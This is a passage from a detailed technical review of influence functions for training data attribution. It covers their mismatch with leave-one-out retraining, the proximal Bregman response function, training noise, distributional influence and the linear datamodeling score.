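Bae and colleagues trained five kinds of network on a tenth of MNIST, deleted 20 randomly chosen training images one at a time, and compared the scores with the results of retraining from a cold start and from a warm start. For cold starts, the Spearman correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.12. LeNet had the highest, and its correlation for warm starts was 0.25. Basu and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.51 for LeNet, using the top 40 images and a high-loss query. The two experiments also differed in their training settings, so the choice of examples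 may not explain the whole gap.

The match also depends on where retraining starts. A warm start stays closer to the small change the formula describes, whereas a cold start can lead to a different minimum. Basu and colleagues compared the two and found similar parameters and similar correlations. They took this as support for using the warm start, which takes less compute. Bae and colleagues found larger differences. For AlexNet, another image network, the Spearman correlation was 0.58 with a warm start and −0.08 with a cold one. For VGG13 it was −0.51 with a warm start and −0.07 with a cold one, so a warm start does not reliably improve the correlation. Correlations from only 20 deletions are very uncertain, but these results give little reason to treat the two starting points as interchangeable. The cold start is the relevant comparison for a user who asks what would have happened if an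 item had never been in the training data.

Pearson and Spearman correlation can also differ widely on the same results. Suppose the predicted effects of five deletions are 10, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the actual effects are 9, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The Pearson correlation is above 0.99 because the one large effect is predicted well. The Spearman correlation is exactly 0 because the scores rank the largest effect correctly but reverse the order of the other four. These scores would satisfy a user looking for the single most influential deletion, but not one who needs the full ranking. Neither correlation depends on the scale of the predictions, so both would be 1 if every score were a tenth of the true effect.

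### A mismatch without a known cause

None of these choices makes the scores predict retraining in general. In the larger networks, the scores often correlated poorly with the results of retraining, even for top-scored examples and warm starts, the conditions under which Koh and Liang had succeeded. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues say that the experiments by Basu and colleagues and by K and Søgaard do not support the claim that the scores approximate retraining in deep networks.

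The tests don't show why some correlations are low. Moving from LeNet to ResNet-50 changes the depth, the number of parameters and the design of the layers together. Moving from Iris to ImageNet also makes each example a far smaller share of the data and leaves the network further from convergence. A low correlation could come from a poor approximation, from noisy retraining, or from comparing a local prediction with a change that isn't local. Bae and colleagues later tried to separate such causes by distinguishing five sources of mismatch.

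Epifano and colleagues say they could not determine where or why the validation procedure breaks down. They conclude that, because the procedure is flawed, there is no evidence that influence functions' explanations are inaccurate. But if the procedure is that flawed, it also can't show that the scores are accurate, so anyone relying on them for a large network would need other evidence that they predict retraining.

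## If the scores do not predict retraining, what do they approximate?

Bae and colleagues proposed that an influence score in a neural network approximates the result of starting from the trained network and undoing its fit to one training example, while keeping its other predictions and its weights close to what they were. They call the resulting parameters the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). In their experiments, the scores matched the PBRF closely in networks where they hardly matched retraining. Whether a user has reason to care about the PBRF depends on what the user wants to know.

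### From retraining to an influence score in five steps

Bae and colleagues started with leave-one-out retraining and changed one thing at a time until they reached the influence calculation. Each change accounts for one source of mismatch between the two.

"If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?" first replaces the cold start, which retrains the network from initialization, with a warm start, which continues from the trained parameters. The warm start is closer to the small change that the formula describes. A network with more parameters than training examples usually has many minima, and the one it reaches depends on where training begins, so the two starts can give different results. This difference is the warm-start gap.

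A model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, can produce this gap. Suppose one training example requires $a + b = 4$ and another requires $a = 3$. Training on both gives $a = 3$ and $b = 1$. If the second example is then deleted, a warm start from these values leaves them unchanged, because they already fit the remaining example perfectly. A cold start from zero, using gradient descent, ends at the point nearest zero where $a + b = 4$, which is $a = 2$ and $b = 2$. The cold start therefore shows that the deleted example raised $a$ from 2 to 3, an effect the warm start misses.

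The proximity gap comes from damping. Adding a constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of the curvature matrix has the same effect as penalizing movement away from the trained parameters $\theta^s$ by $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta^s\rVert^2$. The penalty matters most in directions where the loss is nearly flat. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the formula multiplies the gradient by 9.9 instead of 10 in a direction with curvature 0.1, but by about 990 instead of 100,000 in a direction with curvature 0.00001. Bae and colleagues compare damping with stopping a warm start after a limited number of steps, which also keeps the parameters near their starting point.

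If the original training stopped before it converged, retraining also continues the unfinished training. Suppose that training on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 again, stopped at 3 instead of reaching the mean of 4. Retraining without the 10 moves the fit from 3 to 2, a shift of $-1$. Further training on all four numbers would have moved it to 4, so the shift of $-1$ is the sum of $+1$ from longer training and $-2$ from deleting the 10. Bae and colleagues remove the effect of longer training by replacing the training loss with one that the current parameters already minimise. The non-convergence gap is the difference this replacement makes.

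The last two changes affect only the accuracy of the solution, not the problem itself. Linearisation error comes from using linear and quadratic approximations around the trained parameters instead of running the new optimisation. Solver error comes from approximating multiplication by the inverse of the curvature matrix, because the matrix is too large to invert.

Bae and colleagues use the word "error" only for the last two terms. Running the optimisation itself removes linearisation error, and enough computation removes solver error. The three gaps would remain even if every calculation were exact, because a cold start is a different procedure from a warm start, and retraining with a penalty on movement is different from retraining without one.

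Koh and Liang reported that LiSSA, an algorithm for approximating the product with the inverse matrix, gave more accurate results than the standard alternative, conjugate gradients. Bae and colleagues found that the software used a different damping strength for each algorithm. The two algorithms were therefore solving different problems, which explained the apparent difference in accuracy.

### The proximal Bregman response function

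After the three gaps, what remains is the following optimisation problem, where $f(\theta, x_i)$ is the network's output on training example $i$:

$$\theta_{\text{PBRF}}(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i\big(f(\theta, x_i), f(\theta^s, x_i)\big) - \varepsilon L(z, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta^s\rVert^2$$

Setting $\varepsilon = 1/N$ again corresponds to removing the example $z$ completely.

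The first term keeps the network's predictions on the training data close to what they were. It measures the change with a Bregman divergence:

$$D_i(y, y^s) = L_i(y) - L_i(y^s) - \nabla L_i(y^s)^\top (y - y^s)$$

Here $L_i(y)$ is the loss on example $i$ when the network outputs $y$, and $y^s$ is the output of the trained network. The divergence is how far the loss at $y$ lies above its tangent at $y^s$. A convex loss never falls below its tangent, so the divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the output hasn't changed.

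For a loss of half the squared error, the label cancels out and the divergence is $\tfrac{1}{2}(y - y^s)^2$, which measures only the distance from the old prediction. The label also cancels for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, where the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predicted probabilities. For example, if a network gives the correct label "dog" a probability of 0.7, raising that to 0.9 would lower the ordinary loss from 0.36 to 0.11 but raise the Bregman divergence from 0 to 0.15. Bae and colleagues describe the term as the training error on a data set whose labels have been replaced by the trained network's own predictions.

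The second term subtracts the loss on $z$, so minimising the whole expression raises that loss. The third is the damping penalty, which keeps the weights close to $\theta^s$.

The PBRF describes how the trained model would change if someone undid its fit to one training example while disturbing its other predictions and its weights as little as possible.

The influence formula follows from this objective in the same way as from the original one. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the trained parameters minimise it by construction, whether or not training had converged, so the gradient there is zero. Its curvature there is $G + \lambda I$, where $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix. This matrix replaces the Hessian and treats the network's outputs as if they depended linearly on the parameters. If the loss is convex in the outputs, $G$ has no negative eigenvalues, and damping then guarantees an inverse. The influence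 score becomes

$$\frac{1}{N}\nabla L(q, \theta^s)^\top (G + \lambda I)^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta^s)$$

Researchers were already using this version of the formula because they can always compute it. Bae and colleagues worked backwards from it to the problem it approximately solves.

With the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, training stopped at 3 and damping of 0.25, every step has a simple answer.

| Procedure for removing the 10 | Result |
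|---|---|
| Retraining from a cold start until it converges | 2 |
| Retraining from a warm start until it converges | 2 |
| Warm start with the damping penalty | 2.25 |
| PBRF | 1.25 |
| Influence estimate | 1.6 |

There is no warm-start gap because the loss has a single minimum, and no solver error because dividing by one number is exact. The linearisation error of 0.35 is the same underestimate caused by leverage. The five distances add up to 1.6, but the influence estimate is only 0.4 away from the retrained model because some of the steps go in opposite directions. The sum is therefore an upper limit on the total mismatch and can be much larger than it.

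### How closely the scores match it

Bae and colleagues computed every stage of the decomposition for each of 20 random deletions per network. The cold start used the original network's initialisation and the same order of batches for the length of the original run. It then trained for an extra half of the original number of epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The other procedures started from the trained network and also ran for half the original number of epochs.

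The experiments covered regression, image classification, image reconstruction and language modelling. Each gap or error is the average distance between the outputs of two successive stages on the training data. The table shows some of the results. Output scales differ between networks, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Network and data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearisation error | Solver error |
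|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 5.827 | 4.435 | 3.280 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

In every row, the three gaps together are far larger than the two errors. The two-layer transformer, the only language model, has the largest errors relative to its gaps. Its errors total about 8, more than a quarter of its smallest gap, while ResNet-20's errors are about a thousandth of its smallest gap.

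As with logistic regression, correlations across deletions test the scores better than these distances do, especially since the PBRF is designed to stay close to the trained network. The next table gives the correlations between the predicted changes in test loss and the changes each procedure produces, for networks trained on a tenth of MNIST. The Spearman correlations with cold-start retraining never exceeded 0.12.

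| Network | Pearson, cold start | Pearson, warm start | Pearson, PBRF | Spearman, PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The scores have a Pearson correlation of at least 0.81 with the PBRF for all five networks. The Spearman correlations are less consistent. LeNet's is only 0.52, so the scores predicted its few large changes well but often put the rest in the wrong order. Two unrelated rankings of 20 deletions would have a correlation beyond about ±0.44 one time in twenty, so 0.52 is only modest evidence that the ranking is informative.

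The −0.55 for the multilayer perceptron may also be unreliable. An appendix to the same paper gives a Pearson correlation of −0.10 for what appears to be the same comparison, while the Spearman correlation and both warm-start figures are unchanged, so one of the two numbers may be a misprint. Neither is evidence that the scores predict cold-start retraining, but there is little reason to conclude that they predict the opposite.

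Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, repeated the comparison with 500 random training examples per network and averaged the results over ten choices of query. They also tested a language model with 810 million parameters, although they could only approximate its PBRF, which they did by running many optimisation steps. On every task, scores that used the Gauss-Newton matrix matched the PBRF better than a plain dot product of the two gradients did. Not all gradient-based scores match the PBRF equally well, so it can help researchers choose between ways of calculating them.

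Another experiment compares the scores with something closer to retraining. Bae and colleagues continued training a multilayer perceptron twice, once on all the data and once without the chosen example. They then added the difference between the two sets of final parameters to the original network's parameters. This removes most of the effect of longer training but keeps the ordinary training loss, with no Bregman term. The table shows Pearson correlations with influence scores, which they calculated here with the Hessian instead of the Gauss-Newton matrix.

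| Data set | Warm start | Difference between two continued runs | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| MNIST | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

The improvement over an ordinary warm start suggests that much of the mismatch in these networks came from unfinished training. It is also better evidence for the scores than their agreement with the PBRF, because a user can easily understand the difference between training this network for longer with and without the example. But both runs start from a network already trained on the example.

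### Does a good match make the scores useful?

Bae and colleagues arrived at the PBRF by changing the target until it differed from the influence estimate only by linearisation and solver error. A close match between the two therefore shows that these errors are small, but not that the PBRF is worth knowing.

Bae and colleagues found that stronger damping reduced both errors but increased the proximity gap, so the scores estimated the PBRF more accurately while the PBRF moved further from retraining. In the four-number example, raising the damping from 0.25 to 99 gives a PBRF shift of −0.01754 and an influence estimate of −0.0175. They agree to within 0.3 per cent, but both are tiny because the penalty almost stops the fit from moving. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) point out in *Steering by Influence* that with extremely strong damping, the score reduces to plain gradient similarity.

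The three gaps don't all have the same justification either. Bae and colleagues argue that the effect of longer training gets in the way for anyone interested in one example, so influence functions are arguably more useful than retraining in this respect. This is convincing for the non-convergence gap, because a user who asks why a particular network misread an X-ray doesn't care what another hundred epochs would have done to the network.

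The warm-start gap is harder to dismiss. A photographer who asks whether an image generator could have produced a picture without their work is asking about a generator that never saw the work, but the PBRF starts from one that was trained on it. In the two-parameter example, the deleted example is why $a$ is 3 instead of 2, but undoing its fit changes nothing because the model already fits it perfectly. The proximity gap doesn't correspond to any user's question, since analysts add damping to make the calculation possible and choose its strength themselves.

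The two-parameter result holds more generally. At $\varepsilon = 1/N$, the Bregman term for the deleted example and the negative loss on it add up to a linear function of the network's output on that example, and the slope is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. If the network fits the example perfectly, the slope is zero and the PBRF is the trained network, so the example has no effect on any query.

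Zhang and Zhang treated near-zero scores for well-fitted examples as a failure of the formula. The same scores are correct when the reference is the PBRF instead of retraining, so evaluating against the PBRF no longer reveals this failure. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know about memorised data, because a network fits such data almost perfectly.

The PBRF may also miss what an example contributed earlier in training. Suppose a network learns to detect whiskers from a handful of cat photographs and then uses the same feature for thousands of others. Undoing its fit to one early photograph while holding its predictions on the rest fixed would leave the whisker detector in place. Grosse and colleagues likewise expect influence functions to miss important nonlinear events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits or a global rearrangement of the network's representations.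 They test their scores against the PBRF but say they do not address how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena they want to understand. Schioppa and colleagues also consider how far two training runs diverge over time, in a separate analysis of five assumptions behind influence functions.

Bae and colleagues defend influence functions by arguing that the uses that motivated them typically don't need exact leave-one-out retraining. To support this, they gave random labels to a tenth of the images in a small MNIST training set and trained a multilayer perceptron on it. They then ranked the images by self-influence, scoring each image against itself as Koh and Liang had done with emails. The top fifth of the PBRF's ranking contained more than 80 per cent of the wrong labels. Influence scores also did much better than random checking.

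This makes sense because a wrong label conflicts with what the network has learned from similar images, so undoing the fit to that label changes the loss on its image a lot and barely affects the others. For this task, the ranking only has to put suspicious images near the top for the user to check by eye. The user doesn't need to know what a network trained without a given image would have looked like.

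The test supports a narrower conclusion than the defence needs, though. It covers one use, on artificial errors, and random checking is an easy baseline to beat. Bae and colleagues did not compare the ranking with checking the images that have the highest loss. Success at finding wrong labels is also weak evidence about uses where the user can't independently check the answer. For example, a user can't tell from reading a document whether it caused an output.

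### How papers in 2026 describe the scores

Many recent papers cite the PBRF, but they interpret it differently. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents it as a way to formulate influence functions without unrealistic assumptions. The PBRF does avoid assuming that training has converged and that the loss has a unique minimum, but it does so by changing the target, so it doesn't help a reader who still wants to know about retraining. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), which studies the influence of groups of examples, introduces the PBRF as what the sum of individual scores approximates.

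Other papers are more cautious. Sindlinger and colleagues still introduce influence functions as estimates of the effect of retraining without an example, but warn that the standard fixes for neural networks change what the scores estimate. *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* (2026) describes the scores as often good approximations of the PBRF, but reports "no universal consensus" on how to interpret them.

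*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* extends the distinction between gaps and errors to other attribution methods. It classifies influence functions as estimating the effect of local re-optimisation after a tiny change in a training example's weight, and leave-one-out as the effect of removing the example and retraining. Its experiments on logistic regression show that the choice of procedure can matter even in a model with a single minimum. In those experiments, ranking examples with the inverse-Hessian formula gave an order almost unrelated to ranking them by the effect of a single gradient step on each.

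The local quantity is the right one for some purposes. Dixon and colleagues use influence scores to choose examples for steering, which means changing a language model's internal activations while it runs. They want examples that express a concept strongly without disturbing the rest of the model's behaviour. The curvature term favours such examples because it gives less weight to parameter changes that would strongly alter the model's other predictions. Choosing them doesn't require knowing how the model would have behaved if trained without them. The method outperformed existing ones at reducing toxic output, among other tasks, which is some evidence that the scores carry useful information about the model as it is.

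In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study which training sentences help a language model learn grammar. They interpret a sentence's score as how much the trained model's preferences respond to giving that sentence more weight, "rather than a direct prediction of retraining without it". They therefore use the scores only to select sentences, and test the selection by retraining. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that did not contain the phenomenon, about 2.5 per cent of the corpus, and trained new models from scratch. In all 15 cases and for all five original models, accuracy fell further than it did after removing a matched random group, by a median of about 12 percentage points. The high-scoring sentences therefore mattered for training as a group, but the experiment did not measure the effect of any single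 sentence.

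## Is retraining a fair test when training is random?

Training a neural network twice on the same data usually gives two different models. The initial parameters and the order of the training examples are random, so the two runs can end at different minima. This variation between runs is called training noise.

A test that deletes one example and retrains once mixes the example's effect with this noise. Suppose a query's loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and deleting a certain example raises the average loss by 0.001. The losses from two independent runs, one with the example and one without, will typically differ by about 0.07. The run without the example will have the higher loss only about 51 per cent of the time. A tester would need 20,000 runs with the example and 20,000 without it to reduce the standard error of the difference in average loss to half the effect.

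The effect of one example is harder to detect in larger data sets. If the effect shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ while the noise stays the same, doubling the data quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it.

### This model or the average model

Because training is random, the question of what would change without a training example can mean two things. Someone explaining a particular model's output wants to know how that model would have differed without the example, while someone choosing data for a future model wants to know the average effect of deleting the example over training runs.

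Answering the question about a particular model requires replaying its training with the same initial parameters and the same batches. If the batch size is fixed, taking an example out of the list moves every later example forward by one place, which changes many of the batches. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) instead leaves the example in its place and gives its loss a weight of zero. In reinforcement learning, a replay can also involve new data, because the agent learns from experience it collects itself. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines the leave-one-out effect by removing one use of one piece of experience from a training run and replaying the rest, including any change in what the agent collects afterwards.

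Even an exact replay can be hard to interpret. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025, later version) points out that training can be chaotic, so a tiny change to the data may send the run to a completely different region of parameters. The replay still correctly shows how deleting an example changes that run, but the change may have little to do with the example's content, because deleting some other example could have caused an equally large jump.

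### Measuring the noise

Nguyen and colleagues measured how often training noise hides the effect of deleting a training example. They treat a trained model as one draw from a probability distribution over parameters, so the leave-one-out effect is a random quantity with a mean and a variance. To make it feasible to retrain without each example in turn, they used very small training sets of 150 images of three handwritten digits and 500 images from CIFAR-10. For each deletion, they trained ten networks with the example and ten without it, and used the last five checkpoints of each run. They then tested whether the mean effect differed from zero for every pair of training and test images. There were 135,000 pairs for the digits and 250,000 for CIFAR-10.

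With a small convolutional network and varying initialisations, the average p-value was 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for CIFAR-10. Even if no deletion had any effect, a well-calibrated test would average 0.5, so 0.692 suggests the test is miscalibrated. The p-values are therefore more useful for comparing settings than as literal probabilities.

Fixing the initialisation and varying only the batches lowered the average to 0.025 for the digits and 0.487 for CIFAR-10, so initialisation contributed more noise than batch order. The average also depended on the type of network. With the initialisation fixed, the average for the digits rose from 0.025 to 0.370 when the network gained a third layer, and to 0.786 for a vision transformer with about as many trainable parameters as the three-layer network.

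Some pairs had effects that clearly stood out from the noise, but they were rare. Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution scores only for these pairs. But finding these pairs requires the repeated retraining that the scores were supposed to replace.

Users also can't identify the trustworthy scores by checking which ones stay the same between runs. On the digits, the cosine similarity between the query's gradient and the training example's gradient was far more consistent than the effect it was meant to estimate. Its average p-value was 0.003, compared with 0.331 for the true effects in the same setting.

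### Influence on a distribution

Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that attribution should predict how the whole distribution of trained models changes when an example is removed. They define an example's distributional influence as the difference between the distribution of a measurement, such as the query's loss, over training runs on all the data and its distribution over runs without the example. There are several ways to measure this difference, including mean influence, which compares the averages, and variance influence, which compares how much the values vary across runs. Wasserstein influence measures how far the values have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For two equally long lists of values, it can be calculated by sorting both lists, pairing the values in order and taking the root mean square of the differences.

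The table gives an invented example with four runs per data set.

| Training data | Query's loss in four runs | Change in mean | Change in variance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 | – | – | – |
| Without A | 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Without B | 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 | 0 | 0.095 | 0.25 |

Removing example B leaves the average loss unchanged but makes the result of any one run much harder to predict. A user who looks only at the average would conclude that B doesn't matter.

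Mlodozeniec and colleagues found the same pattern in a regression task with one input variable. Removing training example 30 changed the mean prediction at a test point the most. Removing example 31 changed the mean only modestly, but that example had the largest Wasserstein influence because the retrained models' predictions varied much more without it.

They also compared the measures on neural networks by removing a random tenth of the training data, 20 separate times, and retraining 50 times after each removal. For every query, they ranked the 20 removals by each measure and checked how much the top two overlapped. The rankings by change in mean and by Wasserstein distance shared 47 per cent of their top two on data about the strength of concrete and 54 per cent on MNIST. The rankings by change in mean and by change in variance shared 8 and 11 per cent, close to the 10 per cent average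 expected from unrelated rankings. The change in mean was therefore almost no help in identifying which data make training more or less repeatable.

Influence functions seem better suited to predicting changes in the mean than in the variance. In these experiments, every method did poorly at predicting changes in variance except unrolled differentiation, which computes an example's effect by differentiating through the whole training run. But in a separate MNIST test, influence functions found training images whose removal made the retrained models agree more with one another.

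*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores a group of training examples by how much less certain the prediction for the query becomes when the group is missing. It computes uncertainty from a Gaussian approximation around one trained network, which avoids repeated training but doesn't measure how much real runs differ. In this approximation, the uncertainty depends on the inputs and not on the labels. Correcting an example's wrong label would leave that example's score unchanged as long as the network stayed the same, so the score is a poor fit for finding labelling errors.

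### Is leave-one-out broken or just noisy?

Basu and colleagues found weak correlations between influence scores and retraining in large networks. Mlodozeniec and colleagues attribute such results mainly to noise and write that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". On this view, a method can correctly predict the small shift in the distribution even though single retrained models vary too much to show it.

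Their evidence comes from a small network trained on the concrete data. They deleted four training examples one at a time, trained 500 models for each deletion and 500 on the full data, and measured the output for one query. Across individual models, the predicted and actual outputs were almost uncorrelated. As they averaged over more runs, the correlation between the predicted and actual means rose towards 0.9.

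This shows that averaging can reveal an effect that isn't visible in single runs, but it is weak evidence for the general claim. Two unrelated sets of four normally distributed values have a correlation of 0.9 or more one time in twenty. The predictions also came from exact unrolled differentiation, so the experiment doesn't show that influence functions would have done as well.

Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, averaged both the scores and the leave-one-out effects over runs on the three digits, and found that the averages did not correlate for any method they tested, including influence functions. Ten initialisations may have been too few, since the correlation on the concrete data approached 0.9 only after hundreds of runs. But with only 150 training images, each deletion should have had an unusually large effect. The influence scores did correlate with the effect of one additional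 training step on the example, which suggests they measured a local change to the trained model.

There is also a reason to expect some mismatch however many runs a tester averages. In the earlier model with two parameters, training on both examples always gives $a = 3$ and $b = 1$. Without the second example, only $a + b = 4$ has to hold, and gradient descent from initial values $a_0$ and $b_0$ stops at

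$$a = 2 + \frac{a_0 - b_0}{2}$$

If the initial values are random with a mean of zero, deleting the example shifts the average of $a$ from 3 to 2 and makes $a$ vary between runs, which it did not do before. The influence function predicts neither change, because the deleted example's score is zero. Training noise can make a good prediction look bad, but this prediction is wrong about the average too.

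In an experiment added to the later version of their paper, Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained ten vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and used influence functions to choose 5,000 of the 50,000 training images to remove. In one condition, they chose a separate list for each model based on its own scores, then retrained it with the same random seed. In the other, they used one list for all ten models, based on the average scores. Both approaches improved accuracy over training on all the images, and the shared list improved it more on average.

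Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that influence functions are more accurate about the distribution than about a particular run. If the scores had been perfect for each run, the individual lists should have done at least as well as the shared list. But averaging ten sets of scores also reduces the noise in them, which could explain the shared list's advantage. The experiment gives developers a good reason to average scores when pruning data, but it can't show that the averaged scores correctly predict the effect of any single image.

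### What the Boltzmann theorem proves

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that influence functions describe distributions. (They prove, too, that unrolled differentiation approaches the influence formula late in training, under certain conditions.) The argument assumes that trained parameters follow a Boltzmann distribution, which makes parameters with a lower loss exponentially more likely:

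$$p_\varepsilon(\theta) \propto \exp\big(-\beta\,[J(\theta) - \varepsilon L(z, \theta)]\big)$$

As before, $J$ is the training loss and $\varepsilon$ is how much weight the example $z$ has lost. When the inverse temperature $\beta$ is small, the models spread over many parameter values, and as it grows they concentrate where the loss is lowest. The motivation for this distribution is that a variant of stochastic gradient descent with extra random noise in every step converges to it.

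The theorem concerns rules that slightly shift each model drawn from the distribution for the full data, based only on the model's parameters. The aim is for the shifted models to be distributed as if the example had less weight. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the shifted distribution and this target, divided by $\beta$. In the low-temperature limit, and for a small enough $\varepsilon$, no smooth, bounded and invertible rule does better than one that shifts each model at a minimum of the loss by the amount the influence formula gives.

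The theorem does not need a convex loss or a single minimum, but it does have other assumptions:

- The training loss reaches its lowest value somewhere, and each example's loss has bounded first, second and third derivatives.
- At the global minima, the curvature in each principal direction is either exactly zero or at least some fixed amount.
- The loss on the downweighted example is the same at every global minimum.
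- A technical condition holds that lets the relevant integrals exist.

The influence formula can be inaccurate even though it is the best rule of this kind. Downweighting an example can favour some minima over others, so the target distribution may contain more models near those minima and fewer near the rest. A small shift can't move a model from one minimum to a distant one. In an appendix, Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that the error disappears to second order in $\varepsilon$ only if downweighting doesn't favour some minima over others.

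The result also covers only small $\varepsilon$, or slight downweighting, so it cannot guarantee a correct prediction for deletion, even on average. In the two-parameter model, the minimum stays at $a = 3$ and $b = 1$ as long as the second example has any weight, but deleting that example turns the single minimum into a line of minima. In the low-temperature limit, every model is also at a global minimum, whereas real training may stop well before reaching one.

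### Testing scores on random halves of the data

Researchers can get a stronger signal by removing many examples at once. The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this and has become a standard test of attribution methods. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, describe how it works:

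1. Draw a number of random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, often half of the full set.
2. Train several models from different random seeds on each subset, and average their outputs for the query.
3. Use the attribution method to predict the output for each subset. For influence functions, this means adding up the scores of the examples involved.
4. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the predicted and the averaged outputs across the subsets.
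5. Repeat this for many queries and average the correlations.

Retraining on random halves of the data gives a stronger signal than removing single examples. If the effects of single examples added up, the outputs for random halves of $N$ examples would have a standard deviation $\sqrt{N}/2$ times that of the single effects, or about 112 times for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

Because the LDS averages over runs, it tests predictions about the average model, not a particular one. Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe it as a test of mean influence and propose versions that use the variance or the Wasserstein distance instead. In their experiments, a difference between the full Hessian and a simplified one showed up in the Wasserstein version but not in the ordinary LDS.

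The LDS does not test single deletions, however. Suppose a training set contains two copies of a photograph and either one is enough for the model to learn from it. Each copy has a leave-one-out effect of zero, because the other remains. But a random half of the data that includes one copy will lack the other about half the time, and then the included copy matters. A method that gives both copies a positive score therefore does better on the LDS than one that correctly gives both zero. If the training set contains fifty copies of a news article, a random half will almost never leave out all fifty, so the LDS can't be used to estimate what the model would have done without the article.

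A high LDS can also hide large errors for individual examples, since each score is only one term in a sum of thousands.

### Correcting the LDS for training noise

Training noise still affects the LDS, because testers can afford only a few runs per subset. For a given query, let $F(S)$ be the average output over all possible runs on subset $S$. A single run gives $F(S)$ plus noise with a mean of zero and a variance of $\sigma_u^2$. Averaging $R$ runs gives an output $\bar f(S)$ with noise variance $\sigma_u^2/R$, so across the subsets

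$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar f) = \sigma_F^2 + \frac{\sigma_u^2}{R}$$

where $\sigma_F^2$ is the variance of $F$. If the retraining seeds are independent of the attribution method, the noise doesn't change the covariance between the method's predictions $G(S)$ and the outputs. It only enlarges the denominator of the correlation:

$$\operatorname{Corr}(G, \bar f) = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(G, F)}{\sigma_G \sqrt{\sigma_F^2 + \sigma_u^2/R}} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_F^2}$$

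Here $\rho$ is the correlation a tester would find with unlimited runs, and $\lambda$ is the noise ratio. Even a perfect method, with $\rho = 1$, cannot be expected to score above $1/\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}$.

Vary and colleagues estimated the noise ratio for three common benchmarks: a ResNet-9 that classifies CIFAR-10 images, a BERT language model that judges whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), and a small GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia text (WikiText-2). The table gives the median ratio over queries for each benchmark and the resulting ceiling for a perfect method.

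| Benchmark | Noise ratio | Ceiling with 1 run | Ceiling with 5 runs | Ceiling with 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

These ceilings are Pearson correlations, but the LDS uses Spearman correlations. If the predictions and outputs are normally distributed, the first two CIFAR-10 ceilings would be about 0.46 and 0.75 on the Spearman scale. With one run per subset, an LDS of 0.45 could come from a nearly perfect method on CIFAR-10 but a mediocre one on QNLI, so scores from different benchmarks are not comparable without a correction.

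The ResNet-9 starts from random parameters in every run, while BERT and GPT-2 start from pretrained ones. This may be why CIFAR-10 is so much noisier, which would fit Nguyen and colleagues' finding that initialisation adds more noise than batch order.

The CIFAR-10 ratio also gives a rough idea of how hard it is to test single deletions. If effects add up and the noise is the same for full and half-sized training sets, the variance of single effects is 12,500 times smaller than the variance between random halves, so the noise ratio for deleting random single images is about 43,000. With one run per deletion, a perfect method would have an expected correlation of about 0.005 with retraining. Raising that to 0.9 would take about 180,000 runs per deleted image. Choosing the highest-scoring images or using warm starts makes the test easier, but if the model is retrained from scratch only once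 for each random deletion, a correlation near zero is almost no evidence about the scores' accuracy.

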